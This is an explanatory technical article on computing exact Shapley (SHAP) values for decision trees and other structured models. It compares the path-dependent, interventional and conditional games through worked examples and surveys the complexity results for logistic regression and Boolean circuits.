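# Exact Shapley values for tree models and other structured models

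## The Shapley value of a prediction and what it costs to compute

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and according to Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, it has since become a central concept of the field, with applications in economics and politics. Machine learning researchers use the rule to explain predictions. The players are a model's input features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and the payoff is the model's output for one input. Each feature receives a number in the units of that output, and the numbers add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave these numbers their usual name, SHAP values, short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations".

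The Shapley value averages over every subset of the features, and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. For some kinds of model, especially decision trees, algorithms can compute the same values without going through every subset. These algorithms are exact only in the sense that they return the Shapley value of a stated game, up to floating-point rounding. Their exactness doesn't show that the game was a good choice.

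### Trees, cover and ensembles

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature with a threshold and sends the input left or right. The input ends in a leaf, and the number stored there is the tree's prediction. A node's cover is the number of training rows that reach it. If a node has cover 400 and its children have covers 300 and 100, three quarters of the training rows that reached the node went to the first child.

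A single tree usually predicts poorly, so practitioners combine many into an ensemble. A random forest averages its trees, and gradient boosting adds up trees that each correct the ones before. The output of both is a sum of tree outputs, perhaps with a scaling factor. The sum can have thousands of terms. For example, the mortality risk model in *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) uses 79 features and 6,765 trees of depth at most 4.

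A much smaller tree is enough to show what the Shapley value does. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, give one under the name Model B. It has two yes/no features, Cough and Fever, and one can read its output as a risk score: 80 points if both are yes, plus 10 points if Cough is yes. The root splits on Cough and both of its children split on Fever, which makes four leaves:

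- Cough no, Fever no: 0
- Cough no, Fever yes: 0
- Cough yes, Fever no: 10
- Cough yes, Fever yes: 90

Each leaf holds a quarter of the training rows, so the average output is 25. The person whose prediction we are explaining has both symptoms and scores 90, which leaves 65 points to divide between Cough and Fever.

### From a prediction to a game

Dividing the 65 points requires knowing what the model would output if it had only some of the features. A coalition is a subset S of the features that we treat as present, with the rest missing. A value function, or game, v assigns a number v(S) to every coalition. An ordinary model has no built-in output for a partial input, so someone has to choose v, and different definitions of "missing" can give different answers.

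The 2018 paper's rule for trees is a walk from the root. At a split on a present feature, follow the branch that the input takes. At a split on a missing feature, follow both branches and weight each by its share of the cover. Then add up the leaves reached, each times its weight. For the person with both symptoms:

| Present features | Leaves reached, with weights | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 10 and 90, at 1/4 each | 25 |
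| Cough | 10 and 90, at 1/2 each | 50 |
| Fever | 0 and 90, at 1/2 each | 45 |
| Cough and Fever | 90 | 90 |

A feature's marginal contribution is the amount it adds when it joins a coalition, which depends on which features are already there. Cough adds 25 if it comes first (50 − 25) and 45 if Fever is already present (90 − 45). Fever adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second. The Shapley value averages over the two possible orders, so Cough gets (25 + 45)/2 = 35 and Fever gets (20 + 40)/2 = 30. They sum to 65, the difference between the value with both features (90) and the value with neither (25).

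With M features there are M! orders. Write N for the set of all features and, for an order R, write P for the features that come before feature i in R. The ordering form of the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\left[v(P \cup \{i\}) - v(P)\right].$$

Many orders put the same set of features ahead of i. If that set is S, there are |S|! ways to arrange its members and (M − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange whatever comes after i, so S turns up in |S|!(M − |S| − 1)! of the M! orders. Collecting equal terms gives the subset form, a sum over every coalition S that leaves out feature i, with a weight w that depends on the size of S:

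$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} w(|S|)\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr], \qquad w(s) = \frac{s!\,(M-s-1)!}{M!}.$$

With two features, both weights are 1/2. With three, the empty coalition and the coalition of both other features each have weight 1/3, and the two coalitions of a single other feature each have weight 1/6. In general, with M features, each coalition size from 0 to M − 1 has a total weight of 1/M, split equally among the coalitions of that size.

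Using only the order in which a tree splits on features, instead of averaging over all orders, can lower a feature's credit when the model comes to depend on it more. An older heuristic by Ando Saabas walks down the input's path and credits each change in the expected output to the feature at that split. On Model B this gives Cough 25 and Fever 40, although the model depends more on Cough. Model A is the same except that it has Fever at the root and no 10-point bonus for Cough, and there the heuristic gives Cough 40 and Fever 20. From Model A to Model B, Cough's credit therefore falls from 40 to 25 despite the bonus, only because the root changed, while its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

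### Four axioms, and what linearity buys

Four conditions pin the Shapley value down.

- **Efficiency:** the values sum to v(N) − v(∅), the prediction minus the value of the empty coalition.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get the same value.
- **Null player:** a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if a game is the sum of two others, each feature's value in it is the sum of its values in those two, and scaling a game scales the values.

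In software, "additivity" often means efficiency, but in game theory it means the sum rule in the last condition.

Shapley proved that no other rule meets all four. Sarpong and Commey (2026) summarise the argument in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. It starts with simple games, each defined by a team of features, that assign 1 to any coalition containing the whole team and 0 to any other. Features outside the team are null players and get zero. The team's members are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency force them to split the 1 equally. Once v(∅) is subtracted, every game is a weighted sum of these team games in exactly one way, so linearity fixes all the values. Model B's game has weights of 25 on the team {Cough}, 20 on {Fever} and 20 on {Cough, Fever}. Cough therefore gets 25 + 20/2 = 35 and Fever gets 20 + 20/2 = 30, as before.

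Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a different set of conditions. One of these is consistency, which requires that a feature's value not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every coalition as before. As shown above, Saabas's heuristic violates this condition. Both uniqueness theorems take the game v as given, so they determine how to divide v but not how to choose it.

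There is a little evidence that people find the division natural. Lundberg and colleagues showed Model A to 34 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, not selected for expertise, and asked them to split its 60 points between the two features. The most common answer was an even split. This is some support for symmetry on one very small tree, and I wouldn't conclude much more from it.

Linearity matters most for computation. Under the walking rule, v(S) for an ensemble is the sum of the trees' own values of v(S), so a feature's Shapley value in the ensemble is the sum of its Shapley values in the individual trees. An algorithm can therefore handle each tree separately, and a thousand trees take a thousand times as much computation as one. This applies only to the quantity that the trees add up to. A boosted classifier typically sums its trees into a log-odds score and then converts the score into a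 probability, so adding the trees' Shapley values explains the score, not the probability.

The same step works inside a tree, because a tree is a sum of its leaves, where each leaf contributes its number if the input reaches it and zero otherwise. In Model B, two leaves hold zero and drop out. The leaf holding 90 has the game 22.5 (nothing present), 45 (Cough), 45 (Fever) and 90 (both), so Cough and Fever get 33.75 each. The leaf holding 10, which requires Cough and no Fever, has the game 2.5, 5, 0 and 0, so Cough gets 1.25 and Fever gets −3.75. Fever's value is negative because this person's fever rules the leaf out. Adding the two leaves gives 35 for Cough and 30 for Fever.

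### The price of enumeration

The ordering form is a poor way to compute Shapley values directly, because M! grows far faster than the number of coalitions. The subset form takes less computation, especially if each v(S) is stored, because the sums for different features use the same coalition values. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which concerns forecasting systems at banks, divides the remaining computation into 2^M distinct evaluations of the game and M·2^(M−1) subtractions that need no further model runs.

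| Features M | Orders M! | Coalitions 2^M | Subtractions M·2^(M−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 1,048,576 | 10,485,760 |
| 30 | 2.7 × 10^32 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 1.6 × 10^10 |
| 79 | 8.9 × 10^116 | 6.0 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^25 |

Evaluating v(S) normally takes most of the computation, and a single evaluation can require many model runs. If missing features take their values from 100 rows of background data, computing exact Shapley values for one prediction with 20 features takes about 100 million model runs.

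In practice, enumeration becomes impractical somewhere between 15 features and the low twenties. The developers of SHAP, the Python library that implements many of these methods, say their enumerating explainer works well for fewer than about 15 features that vary from the background. Only varying features count because a feature whose value equals the background's is a null player, which the enumeration can skip. The explainer also orders coalitions so that each differs from the last by one feature, which can save some model calls. In the tutorial for SHAP's *Exact explainer*, it explains about eight predictions a second on census data with 12 features. Sarpong and Commey put the general limit at 20 features.

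Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, timed the same explainer on small neural networks with 100 background rows and a GPU with 48 GB of memory. The median run took 4 seconds at 16 features and 9 seconds at 20, and from 22 features up the explainer ran out of memory. A program could reduce memory use by working through the coalitions in smaller batches, but the number of coalitions would still double with each added feature. Going by those timings, and allowing for a few seconds of fixed overhead, 30 features would take one to three hours per prediction and 40 features would take months. The medical datasets in *Explainable AI for Trees* have 79, 333 and 2,185 features, and 333 features give about 10^100 coalitions.

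### Rearranging the sum

The function v is rarely an arbitrary list of 2^M numbers. If it has structure, one can rearrange the sum over subsets to avoid enumerating them.

In a model with 100 features and trees of depth 10, reaching a given leaf involves at most 10 tests, so at least 90 features are null players in that leaf's game. Deleting a null player from an order doesn't change any other player's marginal contribution, so we can ignore all 90, which leaves at most 2^10 coalitions to evaluate instead of 2^100.

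The remaining 1,024 coalitions don't need to be evaluated one by one either, because the leaf's game is a product. Under the walking rule, v(S) for one leaf is the leaf's number times one factor per feature on its path, and each factor depends only on whether that feature is present. Suppose feature j contributes the factor a_j when present and b_j when missing. Multiplying out the expressions (b_j + a_j z) for all the path's features other than i gives a polynomial in z, and its coefficient of z^k is the sum of the factor products over all coalitions of size k. Since the Shapley weight depends only on a coalition's size, these few coefficients can replace the separate coalition values.

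In the leaf with value 90, the only feature other than Cough is Fever, whose factor is 1/2 when missing and 1 when present, so the polynomial for Cough's share is 1/2 + z. Weighting each coefficient by 1/2 and adding gives 0.75. Cough's factor rises from 1/2 when missing to 1 when present, a gain of 1/2, so its share is 90 × 1/2 × 0.75 = 33.75, as before.

Lundberg and colleagues used this kind of bookkeeping to build TreeSHAP, the first polynomial-time algorithm for tree ensembles. For T trees with at most L leaves and depth at most D, it takes time proportional to TLD², compared with TL·2^M for brute force with the walking rule. They report that TreeSHAP explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 over 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

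Trees are the best-known case, but the related work in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists exact methods for linear models, Gaussian processes, graph neural networks and nearest-neighbour data valuation, each exploiting its own regularity. Without such a regularity, people usually estimate Shapley values by sampling coalitions for models with more than about twenty features.

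## Deciding what a missing feature means

The walk through the tree that gave Cough 35 points and Fever 30 is one of four common ways to fill in a missing feature. These can give different attributions for the same prediction, so we have to choose the game before the algorithm.

### Four games

Let x be the input whose prediction we want to explain, f the model, and S̄ the features outside the coalition S. Let (x_S, b_S̄) be the input that takes x's values on the features in S and b's values on the rest.

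The baseline game fills the gaps from one fixed reference input b:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S}).$$

This method needs only the reference row b. Its Shapley values sum to f(x) − f(b), so it suits questions that make a specific comparison, such as why one loan applicant scored lower than another.

The interventional game does the same for each of the m rows of a background dataset and takes the average:

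$$v(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} f(x_S, b^{(r)}_{\bar S}).$$

By linearity, a feature's interventional value is the average of its baseline values over the m rows. If the rows come from the population of interest, v(S) approaches E[f(x_S, X_S̄)] as m grows, where X is a random member of that population. The features in S stay at x's values while the others vary as they do in the population, regardless of x_S. This game is also called marginal or off-manifold.

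The conditional game does use what x_S suggests about the rest:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right].$$

If Cough is present and Fever is missing, the conditional game averages over the Fever values of people who cough, whereas the interventional game averages over everyone's. The conditional game therefore needs the distribution of the missing features given the present ones, for every coalition. Data with continuous features rarely contain a row that matches x exactly on S, so these distributions have to be estimated. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) points to the shapr package, which offers a broad range of estimators. Exact computation is also hard, as the next section explains.

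The path-dependent game is the walking rule. Suppose node t has cover c_t, splits on feature j, and has a left child l and a right child r. Then

$$v_t(S) = \begin{cases} v_{\text{the child } x \text{ goes to}}(S) & \text{if } j \in S,\\[4pt] \dfrac{c_l}{c_t}\,v_l(S) + \dfrac{c_r}{c_t}\,v_r(S) & \text{if } j \notin S. \end{cases}$$

At a leaf, v_t(S) is the value stored at the leaf. The value at the root is the tree's v(S). This game uses only the covers, which the model file already records, so anyone with the file can compute the values without the training data.

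Software often makes the choice silently. Since version 0.47, SHAP's tree explainer has defaulted to a setting called "auto", which uses the interventional game if the user passes a background dataset and the path-dependent game otherwise. Passing this optional argument therefore changes which quantity is computed. shapiq, another Python library, uses the path-dependent game by default.

### One function, four answers

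This example uses Model B's function again (90 for both symptoms, 10 for Cough alone, 0 otherwise). The two symptoms were independent in the last section, but here they are correlated. Of 100 training rows, 40 have both symptoms, 10 have only Cough, 10 have only Fever and 40 have neither. The average output is (40 × 90 + 10 × 10)/100 = 37. A person with both symptoms still scores 90, which leaves 53 points to divide between Cough and Fever.

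For the interventional game, let the training rows serve as the background. They come in four kinds, and each kind gives a baseline game:

| Background row | Number of rows | v(none) | v(Cough) | v(Fever) | v(both) | Cough's value | Fever's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 40 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Cough only | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 80 |
| Fever only | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
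| neither | 40 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 50 | 40 |

This person differs from someone with only a cough in having a fever, so Fever gets all 80 points in that comparison. Averaging over the 100 rows gives Cough 0.1 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 29 and Fever 0.1 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 24. A background of only healthy people would have given Cough 50 and Fever 40, so the game also depends on the background.

For the conditional game, 40 of the 50 people who cough also have a fever, so v(Cough) = 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74. Likewise, 40 of the 50 people with a fever also cough, so v(Fever) = 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 0 = 72.

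The path-dependent game is defined on a tree, and two different trees compute this function. In the tree with Cough at the root, if Cough is present and Fever is missing, the walk follows the Cough branch and then splits by cover, 40 rows to 10, which gives 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74. If Fever is present and Cough is missing, the walk splits at the root, 50 rows to 50, and then follows the Fever branch on each side, which gives 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 0 = 45. With Fever at the root, the same steps give 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 = 50 for Cough alone and 72 for Fever alone.

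| Game | v(none) | v(Cough) | v(Fever) | v(both) | Cough's value | Fever's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, Cough at the root | 37 | 74 | 45 | 90 | 41 | 12 |
| Path-dependent, Fever at the root | 37 | 50 | 72 | 90 | 15.5 | 37.5 |
| Interventional | 37 | 50 | 45 | 90 | 29 | 24 |
| Conditional | 37 | 74 | 72 | 90 | 27.5 | 25.5 |

For example, in the top row Cough gets half of (74 − 37) + (90 − 45), which is 41. Every row adds up to 53 and gives the exact Shapley values of its game.

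Each path-dependent row takes one of its middle entries from the conditional game and the other from the interventional game, because a node's cover counts only the rows that passed the splits above it. If the root splits on Cough, the covers at the Fever split on the coughing branch count only coughing people, so knowing about the cough changes the weights for fever, as in the conditional game. The root keeps its 50/50 weights even when the fever is known, as in the interventional game, although 80% of people with a fever cough. The order of the splits therefore determines which known features can change the weights for others, and the training algorithm chose that order on different grounds.

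*Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls this the path dependency problem. The problem disappears when features are independent, because knowing one feature then gives no information about another. Sarpong and Commey point out that the interventional and conditional games agree only under independence, and in that case the path-dependent game agrees with both.

### The same function, ranked two ways

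A hand-made example with two symptoms could be unrepresentative. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) built a case meant to rule out the obvious defence that training picks the best tree, so only one tree matters.

Their function has two inputs between −1 and 1. It returns 2.03 when X₂ is negative. When X₂ is positive, it returns 1 if X₁ is negative and 2 if X₁ is positive. One tree splits first on X₂ and another splits first on X₁, and they give the same output for every input. Both inputs are negative in 33% of the data, only X₁ is positive in 1%, only X₂ is positive in 27%, and both are positive in 39%. The average variance left after the first split is about 0.160 for the tree that starts with X₂ and 0.158 for the one that starts with X₁. Tree-growing algorithms choose splits by scores like this, so a slightly different sample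 could produce either tree.

Consider the 27% of inputs where only X₂ is positive. The model outputs 1 there against an average of 1.74, so the features share −0.74. Their parameters give these values:

| Game | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, X₂ at the root | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, X₁ at the root | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

The feature that lowers the prediction most depends on the tree. This can matter in lending. Filom and colleagues note that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell declined applicants the main factors behind the decision. A lender using path-dependent values could retrain on nearly the same data, make the same decisions and give applicants different reasons.

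A game has implementation invariance if two models with identical outputs always get identical attributions. The interventional and conditional games have this property because their formulas refer only to f and the data. A game that averages the two branches at a split on a missing feature lacks it, and replacing the averaging rule isn't enough to restore it. *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* (Campbell, Roder and colleagues, 2021) proposed a game that instead exits a tree when it reaches a split on a missing feature. Filom and colleagues found two equivalent trees that get different attributions under this game too.

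More data doesn't help either. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, proved that there are a distribution, an input and two trees for which two things hold:

- The trees make the same prediction everywhere, yet their path-dependent values differ.
- As the number of rows behind the covers goes to infinity, the path-dependent value doesn't converge to the population's interventional value.

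The Cough and Fever data show both. As rows accumulate in the proportions 40, 10, 10 and 40, the covers converge to the shares used above. Cough's path-dependent value converges to 41 or 15.5, depending on which feature is at the root, and its interventional value converges to 29.

The theorem proves only that bad cases exist and doesn't establish how large the error is on ordinary models. Liu and colleagues drew two features with a mild correlation of 0.3, trained a tuned XGBoost model (a widely used form of gradient boosting) and compared each method with the model's true interventional values. They repeated this 100 times. The error of path-dependent TreeSHAP didn't shrink as the number of rows grew, while the error of values computed against a background dataset fell substantially. Even at zero correlation, the path-dependent values were less accurate, because each node's weights use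 only the rows that reached that node.

They also explained XGBoost models on public benchmark datasets, splitting each model into main effects and interactions and measuring the average size of each part. In 33 of 96 datasets, the cover-based method differed by more than 30% from a calculation with the full background on at least one of the leading parts. A calculation with only 100 background rows differed that much in 9 datasets. Most datasets passed this fairly generous test of the cover-based method, but a user can't tell from the path-dependent values alone whether theirs would.

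### Faithful to the model or to the data

Researchers have disagreed about whether interventional values are the right target. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional game and used interventional averages only as an approximation that assumed independent features. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that the approximation was the better definition and that efforts to "improve" it were misguided.

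Their simplest example is a model that returns its first input and ignores the second: f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, each input is 0 or 1 equally often, and the two are always equal. The model outputs 1 for the input (1, 1) and 1/2 on average, so the two Shapley values must sum to 1/2. In the conditional game, learning x₂ = 1 reveals that x₁ = 1, so v({2}) = 1 and each feature gets 1/4. In the interventional game, v({2}) stays at 1/2, and the ignored feature gets zero.

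Their general argument is causal. They distinguish a property of a person from the number that someone feeds into the program. Properties may cause one another, but the argument needs no causal model of the outside world, only the fact that the program's inputs cause its output. To find out what one input does, they set it and leave the others as they were, which means averaging over the others without conditioning on the input they set.

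Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, accepted this for some purposes and not for others. They trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults on data from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and then moved the features one at a time to their average values. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted log-odds of default much faster than following the conditional one. But the test leaves little room for any other result. In a linear model with coefficient β and feature average μ, feature i's interventional value is

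$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i),$$

which is exactly how much the score moves when the feature goes to its average. The experiment shows that conditional values answer some other question, and an applicant who wants a different decision from this model isn't asking it.

Their other example was a search for genes. They took gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response from those 40 plus noise. They then predicted the response with a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40, because credit spread to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. This is useful to a biologist looking for candidates to test in the lab, who uses the model only to find those genes.

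Chen and colleagues also found a faster way to get a similar result, which was to fit an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features, and use interventional values. Estimating the matrices for the conditional values took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds. This is a strong reason for researchers who can choose their model to account for correlations in the model instead of the explanation.

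Critics object that interventional values depend on inputs that may never occur. In the Cough and Fever example, the interventional v(Cough) puts half its weight on a person with a cough and no fever, although only a fifth of coughing people have no fever. With stronger correlations or many features, most of the mixed inputs can be impossible. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, call this a garbage-in-garbage-out problem, since nobody trained or tested the model on such inputs.

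They show the damage on an outlier detector that is an ensemble of trees. In their synthetic data, each of the 20 features is a noisy reading of one hidden yes/no variable. In 1% of the rows, the first five features are readings of the opposite value, and those rows are the outliers. The detector classified every row correctly, and a good explanation of an outlier should give the five largest values to those five features. The interventional values failed for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional values failed far less often. The interventional calculation mixes features from different rows, which can create an outlier even when both rows are ordinary. This test is close to the best case for the conditional game, because the outlier label depends on correlations between features and the experimenters knew the true distribution, which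 in practice has to be estimated.

A related complaint is that a model's owner can hide its dependence on a feature from interventional Shapley values. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns over $50,000, then tuned it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The tuned network gave the same prediction as the original on 98.5% of the data, but the interventional importance of sex fell to zero. The conditional values were similar for both networks. Frye and colleagues also cite earlier attacks by Slack and colleagues and by Dimanov and colleagues that exploit the same weakness.

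Suppose, in the earlier example of the ignored feature, that x₂ is a person's sex and x₁ is a perfect proxy for it. A model that reads only x₁ gives sex an interventional value of zero. Janzing and colleagues consider this correct, because changing the entry for sex would not change the model's output. Frye and colleagues consider it misleading, because it hides the fact that the model treats men and women differently. Both descriptions of the model are true. The two sides disagree about whether "the model uses sex" refers to the formula or to the information that reaches it, which no theorem about Shapley values can settle.

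Whether unrealistic inputs are a problem is less clear-cut. Liu and colleagues point out that someone studying a model may well want to know how it behaves outside its training data. They add that if the goal is to explain the real-world relationship behind the data, the answer on such inputs depends on extrapolation that the data can't check. People may also find the less realistic games easier to follow. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated as clearest a variant that draws every missing feature independently, which produces even less realistic inputs than the interventional game. Those ratings don't show that the variant's explanations are correct.

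### What the path-dependent game has going for it

Some recent work still prefers the path-dependent game. Li, Yu and Low (2026) use it in *TreeGrad-Ranker* because interventional explanations can be manipulated, and they describe it as a convenient approximation to the conditional distribution. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) likewise classifies it as "true to the data".

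Little evidence supports that label. Filom and colleagues show that the path-dependent game estimates neither the interventional nor the conditional game, even with very large datasets. In the Cough and Fever example, the interventional values are within 1.5 points of the conditional ones, while the path-dependent values are off by 13.5 points for one tree and 12 for the other. Frye and colleagues compared all three kinds of values on a random forest that predicted LSD use from ten other drugs. To see what the conditional values measure, they retrained the forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features, and the accuracy each feature added matched the conditional values. TreeSHAP's values roughly matched the interventional ones but gave extra credit to the most predictive feature, since trees tend to split on such features first.

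The path-dependent game can also be manipulated. Whoever builds the Cough and Fever tree can give Cough either 41 points or 15.5 by changing the order of two splits, without changing any prediction.

The practical advantage of path-dependent TreeSHAP is that it needs no background data, so it can be used when privacy rules or a lost dataset leave only the model file. It is also fast. For 8,000 predictions from a small XGBoost model, Liu and colleagues timed it at 0.09 seconds, compared with 295 seconds for SHAP's interventional version with 8,000 background rows. Newer algorithms have closed most of that gap.

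### Choosing by purpose

The interventional game suits questions about what the model does with its inputs, such as debugging, giving reasons for a decision, or finding how a different entry would change the score. The background rows are best taken from the group that the person being scored should be compared with. If there is one natural comparison, the baseline game can be used instead. Either game explains how the model's output depends on the entries in its input. Neither predicts what would happen if a person's income really rose, because other features would probably change as well.

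The conditional game suits questions about which features carry information about the outcome, or whether a model tracks a sensitive attribute through proxies. It takes time to estimate and test the distributions it needs. It can also give credit to a feature the model never reads, and anyone who sees the results should know that in advance. If the model can still be changed, fitting one that shares weight among correlated features may be less work.

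The path-dependent game is useful when there is no background data, or for a quick first look. It is reasonable when the features are close to independent. When they are not, it is better to avoid comparing its rankings across retrained models and, if any data are available, to compute interventional values for a few hundred predictions and check whether the top features agree.

A report should name the game next to the Shapley values, along with the background rows or the fitted distribution, because "computed with TreeSHAP" could refer to at least two games.

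## Judging whether exact computation is feasible

Four things determine whether Shapley values can be computed exactly without going through all 2^M coalitions: the class of model, the game, the distribution of the data and the scale of the output. It helps to specify all four before looking for an algorithm, because changing one of them can make a tractable problem intractable.

For a gradient-boosted classifier with 200 features and 1,000 background rows, exact interventional Shapley values are easy to compute for the log-odds. For the predicted probabilities, or for the conditional game on the same rows, no known algorithm is guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time.

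"Easy" here means solvable in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the model and data. "Hard" means that a polynomial-time algorithm for the problem would give one for every problem in NP, the class of yes/no problems whose solutions are quick to check. Many of the results below establish a stronger property, #P-hardness. The class #P ("sharp P") contains problems of counting solutions, such as counting the inputs that make a logical formula true. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give polynomial-time algorithms for all of these counting problems, which almost no computer scientist expects to exist.

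### With independent features, find the average output

If the features are independent, the interventional and conditional games agree. For this case, *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) proves that computing any model's Shapley values is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as computing its expected output. The expected output has to be computable for any probabilities of the feature values, not only the ones in the data.

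One direction follows from efficiency. The Shapley values sum to f(x) − E[f], so subtracting their sum from f(x) gives E[f].

The other direction recovers the Shapley values from a few expected outputs. Suppose that all features are yes/no and that the input x has "yes" everywhere. (Other discrete features reduce to this case, because all that matters is whether a feature equals its value in x.) To find feature i's Shapley value, we fix the feature at "yes" and call the function of the other M − 1 features G. Let A_k be the sum of G's coalition values over all coalitions of size k. These sums are all we need, because the Shapley weight depends only on a coalition's size.

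Now make each of the other features present with probability q, independently. A present feature is "yes", and a missing one is "yes" with its usual probability p, so overall the feature is "yes" with probability q + (1 − q)p. The features are still independent, so the expected output of G under these new probabilities is something we can compute. It is also an average over coalitions:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[G] = \sum_{k=0}^{M-1} q^k(1-q)^{M-1-k}A_k.$$

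Choosing M different values of q gives M linear equations for the M unknown sums. Repeating this with feature i fixed at "no" gives the remaining sums.

In Model B with independent symptoms, fixing Cough at "yes" leaves G = 10 + 80 × Fever, where Fever has probability 1/2. With q = 1/2, Fever's probability rises to 3/4 and the expected output is 70. With q = 3/4, it rises to 7/8 and the expected output is 80. So A₀/2 + A₁/2 = 70 and A₀/4 + 3A₁/4 = 80, which gives A₀ = 50 and A₁ = 90. With Cough fixed at "no", the output is 0, so the differences between "yes" and "no" are also 50 and 90. Learning that the patient has a cough raises its probability from 1/2 to 1, so Cough adds half of each difference, 25 or 45. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 35, as before.

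The theorem is more a proof of feasibility than a practical method. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, note that solving this kind of linear system can amplify rounding errors, and practical algorithms avoid doing so. But the theorem reduces the question of feasibility to whether we can compute the model's average output.

- For a linear regression, the average output is the model's output at the average input.
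- For a decision tree, it is the sum over leaves of the leaf's number times the probability of reaching it. With independent features that probability is a product along the path.
- For a sum of trees, it is the sum of the trees' averages.

All three are therefore easy. Logistic regression is hard if its output is a probability. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing its average output is #P-hard even when every feature is a fair coin flip, by a reduction from counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums.

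A small case shows how a counting problem arises in such a simple model. Suppose three features have weights 1, 2 and 3, all scaled up until the logistic curve is almost a step. The average output is then almost exactly the share of subsets of 1, 2 and 3 whose sum exceeds the threshold set by the intercept. Five of the eight subsets have a sum above 2.5, and three have a sum above 3.5. The difference, two, is the number of subsets that sum to exactly 3, half the total. With 100 numbers of 30 digits each, nobody knows a fast way to count the subsets that sum to half the total.

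The hardness comes from weights with many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, the weighted sum of the features can take only a modest number of values, and a program can tabulate the probability of each. Exact computation on the probability scale may therefore be feasible for a logistic regression with coarsely rounded coefficients.

### Shapley values that count

For yes/no classifiers, the link to counting is even more direct. Let f be a classifier that outputs 1 or 0 on M yes/no features, with all 2^M inputs equally likely. The value of the empty coalition is then the share of inputs that f accepts. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, combine this with efficiency to get an identity:

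$$\#\{\text{inputs that } f \text{ accepts}\} = 2^M\Bigl(f(x) - \sum_i \phi_i\Bigr).$$

Their example is a rule for accepting conference papers. A paper must follow the guidelines and have either a deep theoretical result or both a new framework and nice applications. For a paper that has everything except the deep result, the Shapley values are 23/64 for the guidelines, −9/64 for the missing result, and 15/64 each for the framework and the applications. They sum to 44/64. The rule accepts this paper, so the number of acceptable combinations is 16 × (1 − 44/64) = 5. Counting by hand gives the same number, since four combinations follow the guidelines and have a deep result, and one more follows the guidelines and has the framework and applications but no deep result.

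If inputs are uniformly distributed, the Shapley values of a logical formula at any input x sum to the formula's value at x minus the fraction of inputs that satisfy it. A fast algorithm for the Shapley values of arbitrary formulas would therefore also count their satisfying inputs, which is #P-hard.

It also helps explain which classifiers are easy. A Boolean circuit computes a yes/no output through AND, OR and NOT gates. It is deterministic if no two inputs of any OR gate can be true at once, which means the probabilities at each OR gate add. It is decomposable if the inputs of each AND gate depend on separate features, which means the probabilities at each AND gate multiply when features are independent. With both properties and independent features, a single pass through the circuit gives the average output. A decision tree can be written as such a circuit, because an input reaches only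 one leaf and the tests on a path can be merged so that each concerns a different feature.

Arenas and colleagues proved that Shapley values are computable in polynomial time for circuits that are both deterministic and decomposable, and that dropping either property makes the problem #P-hard. "A and B" means the same as "not (not A or not B)", so any circuit can be rewritten without AND gates, which makes it trivially decomposable. Removing the OR gates in the same way makes it trivially deterministic. A polynomial-time algorithm that needed only one of the properties would therefore work for every circuit, and the problem is #P-hard for circuits in general.

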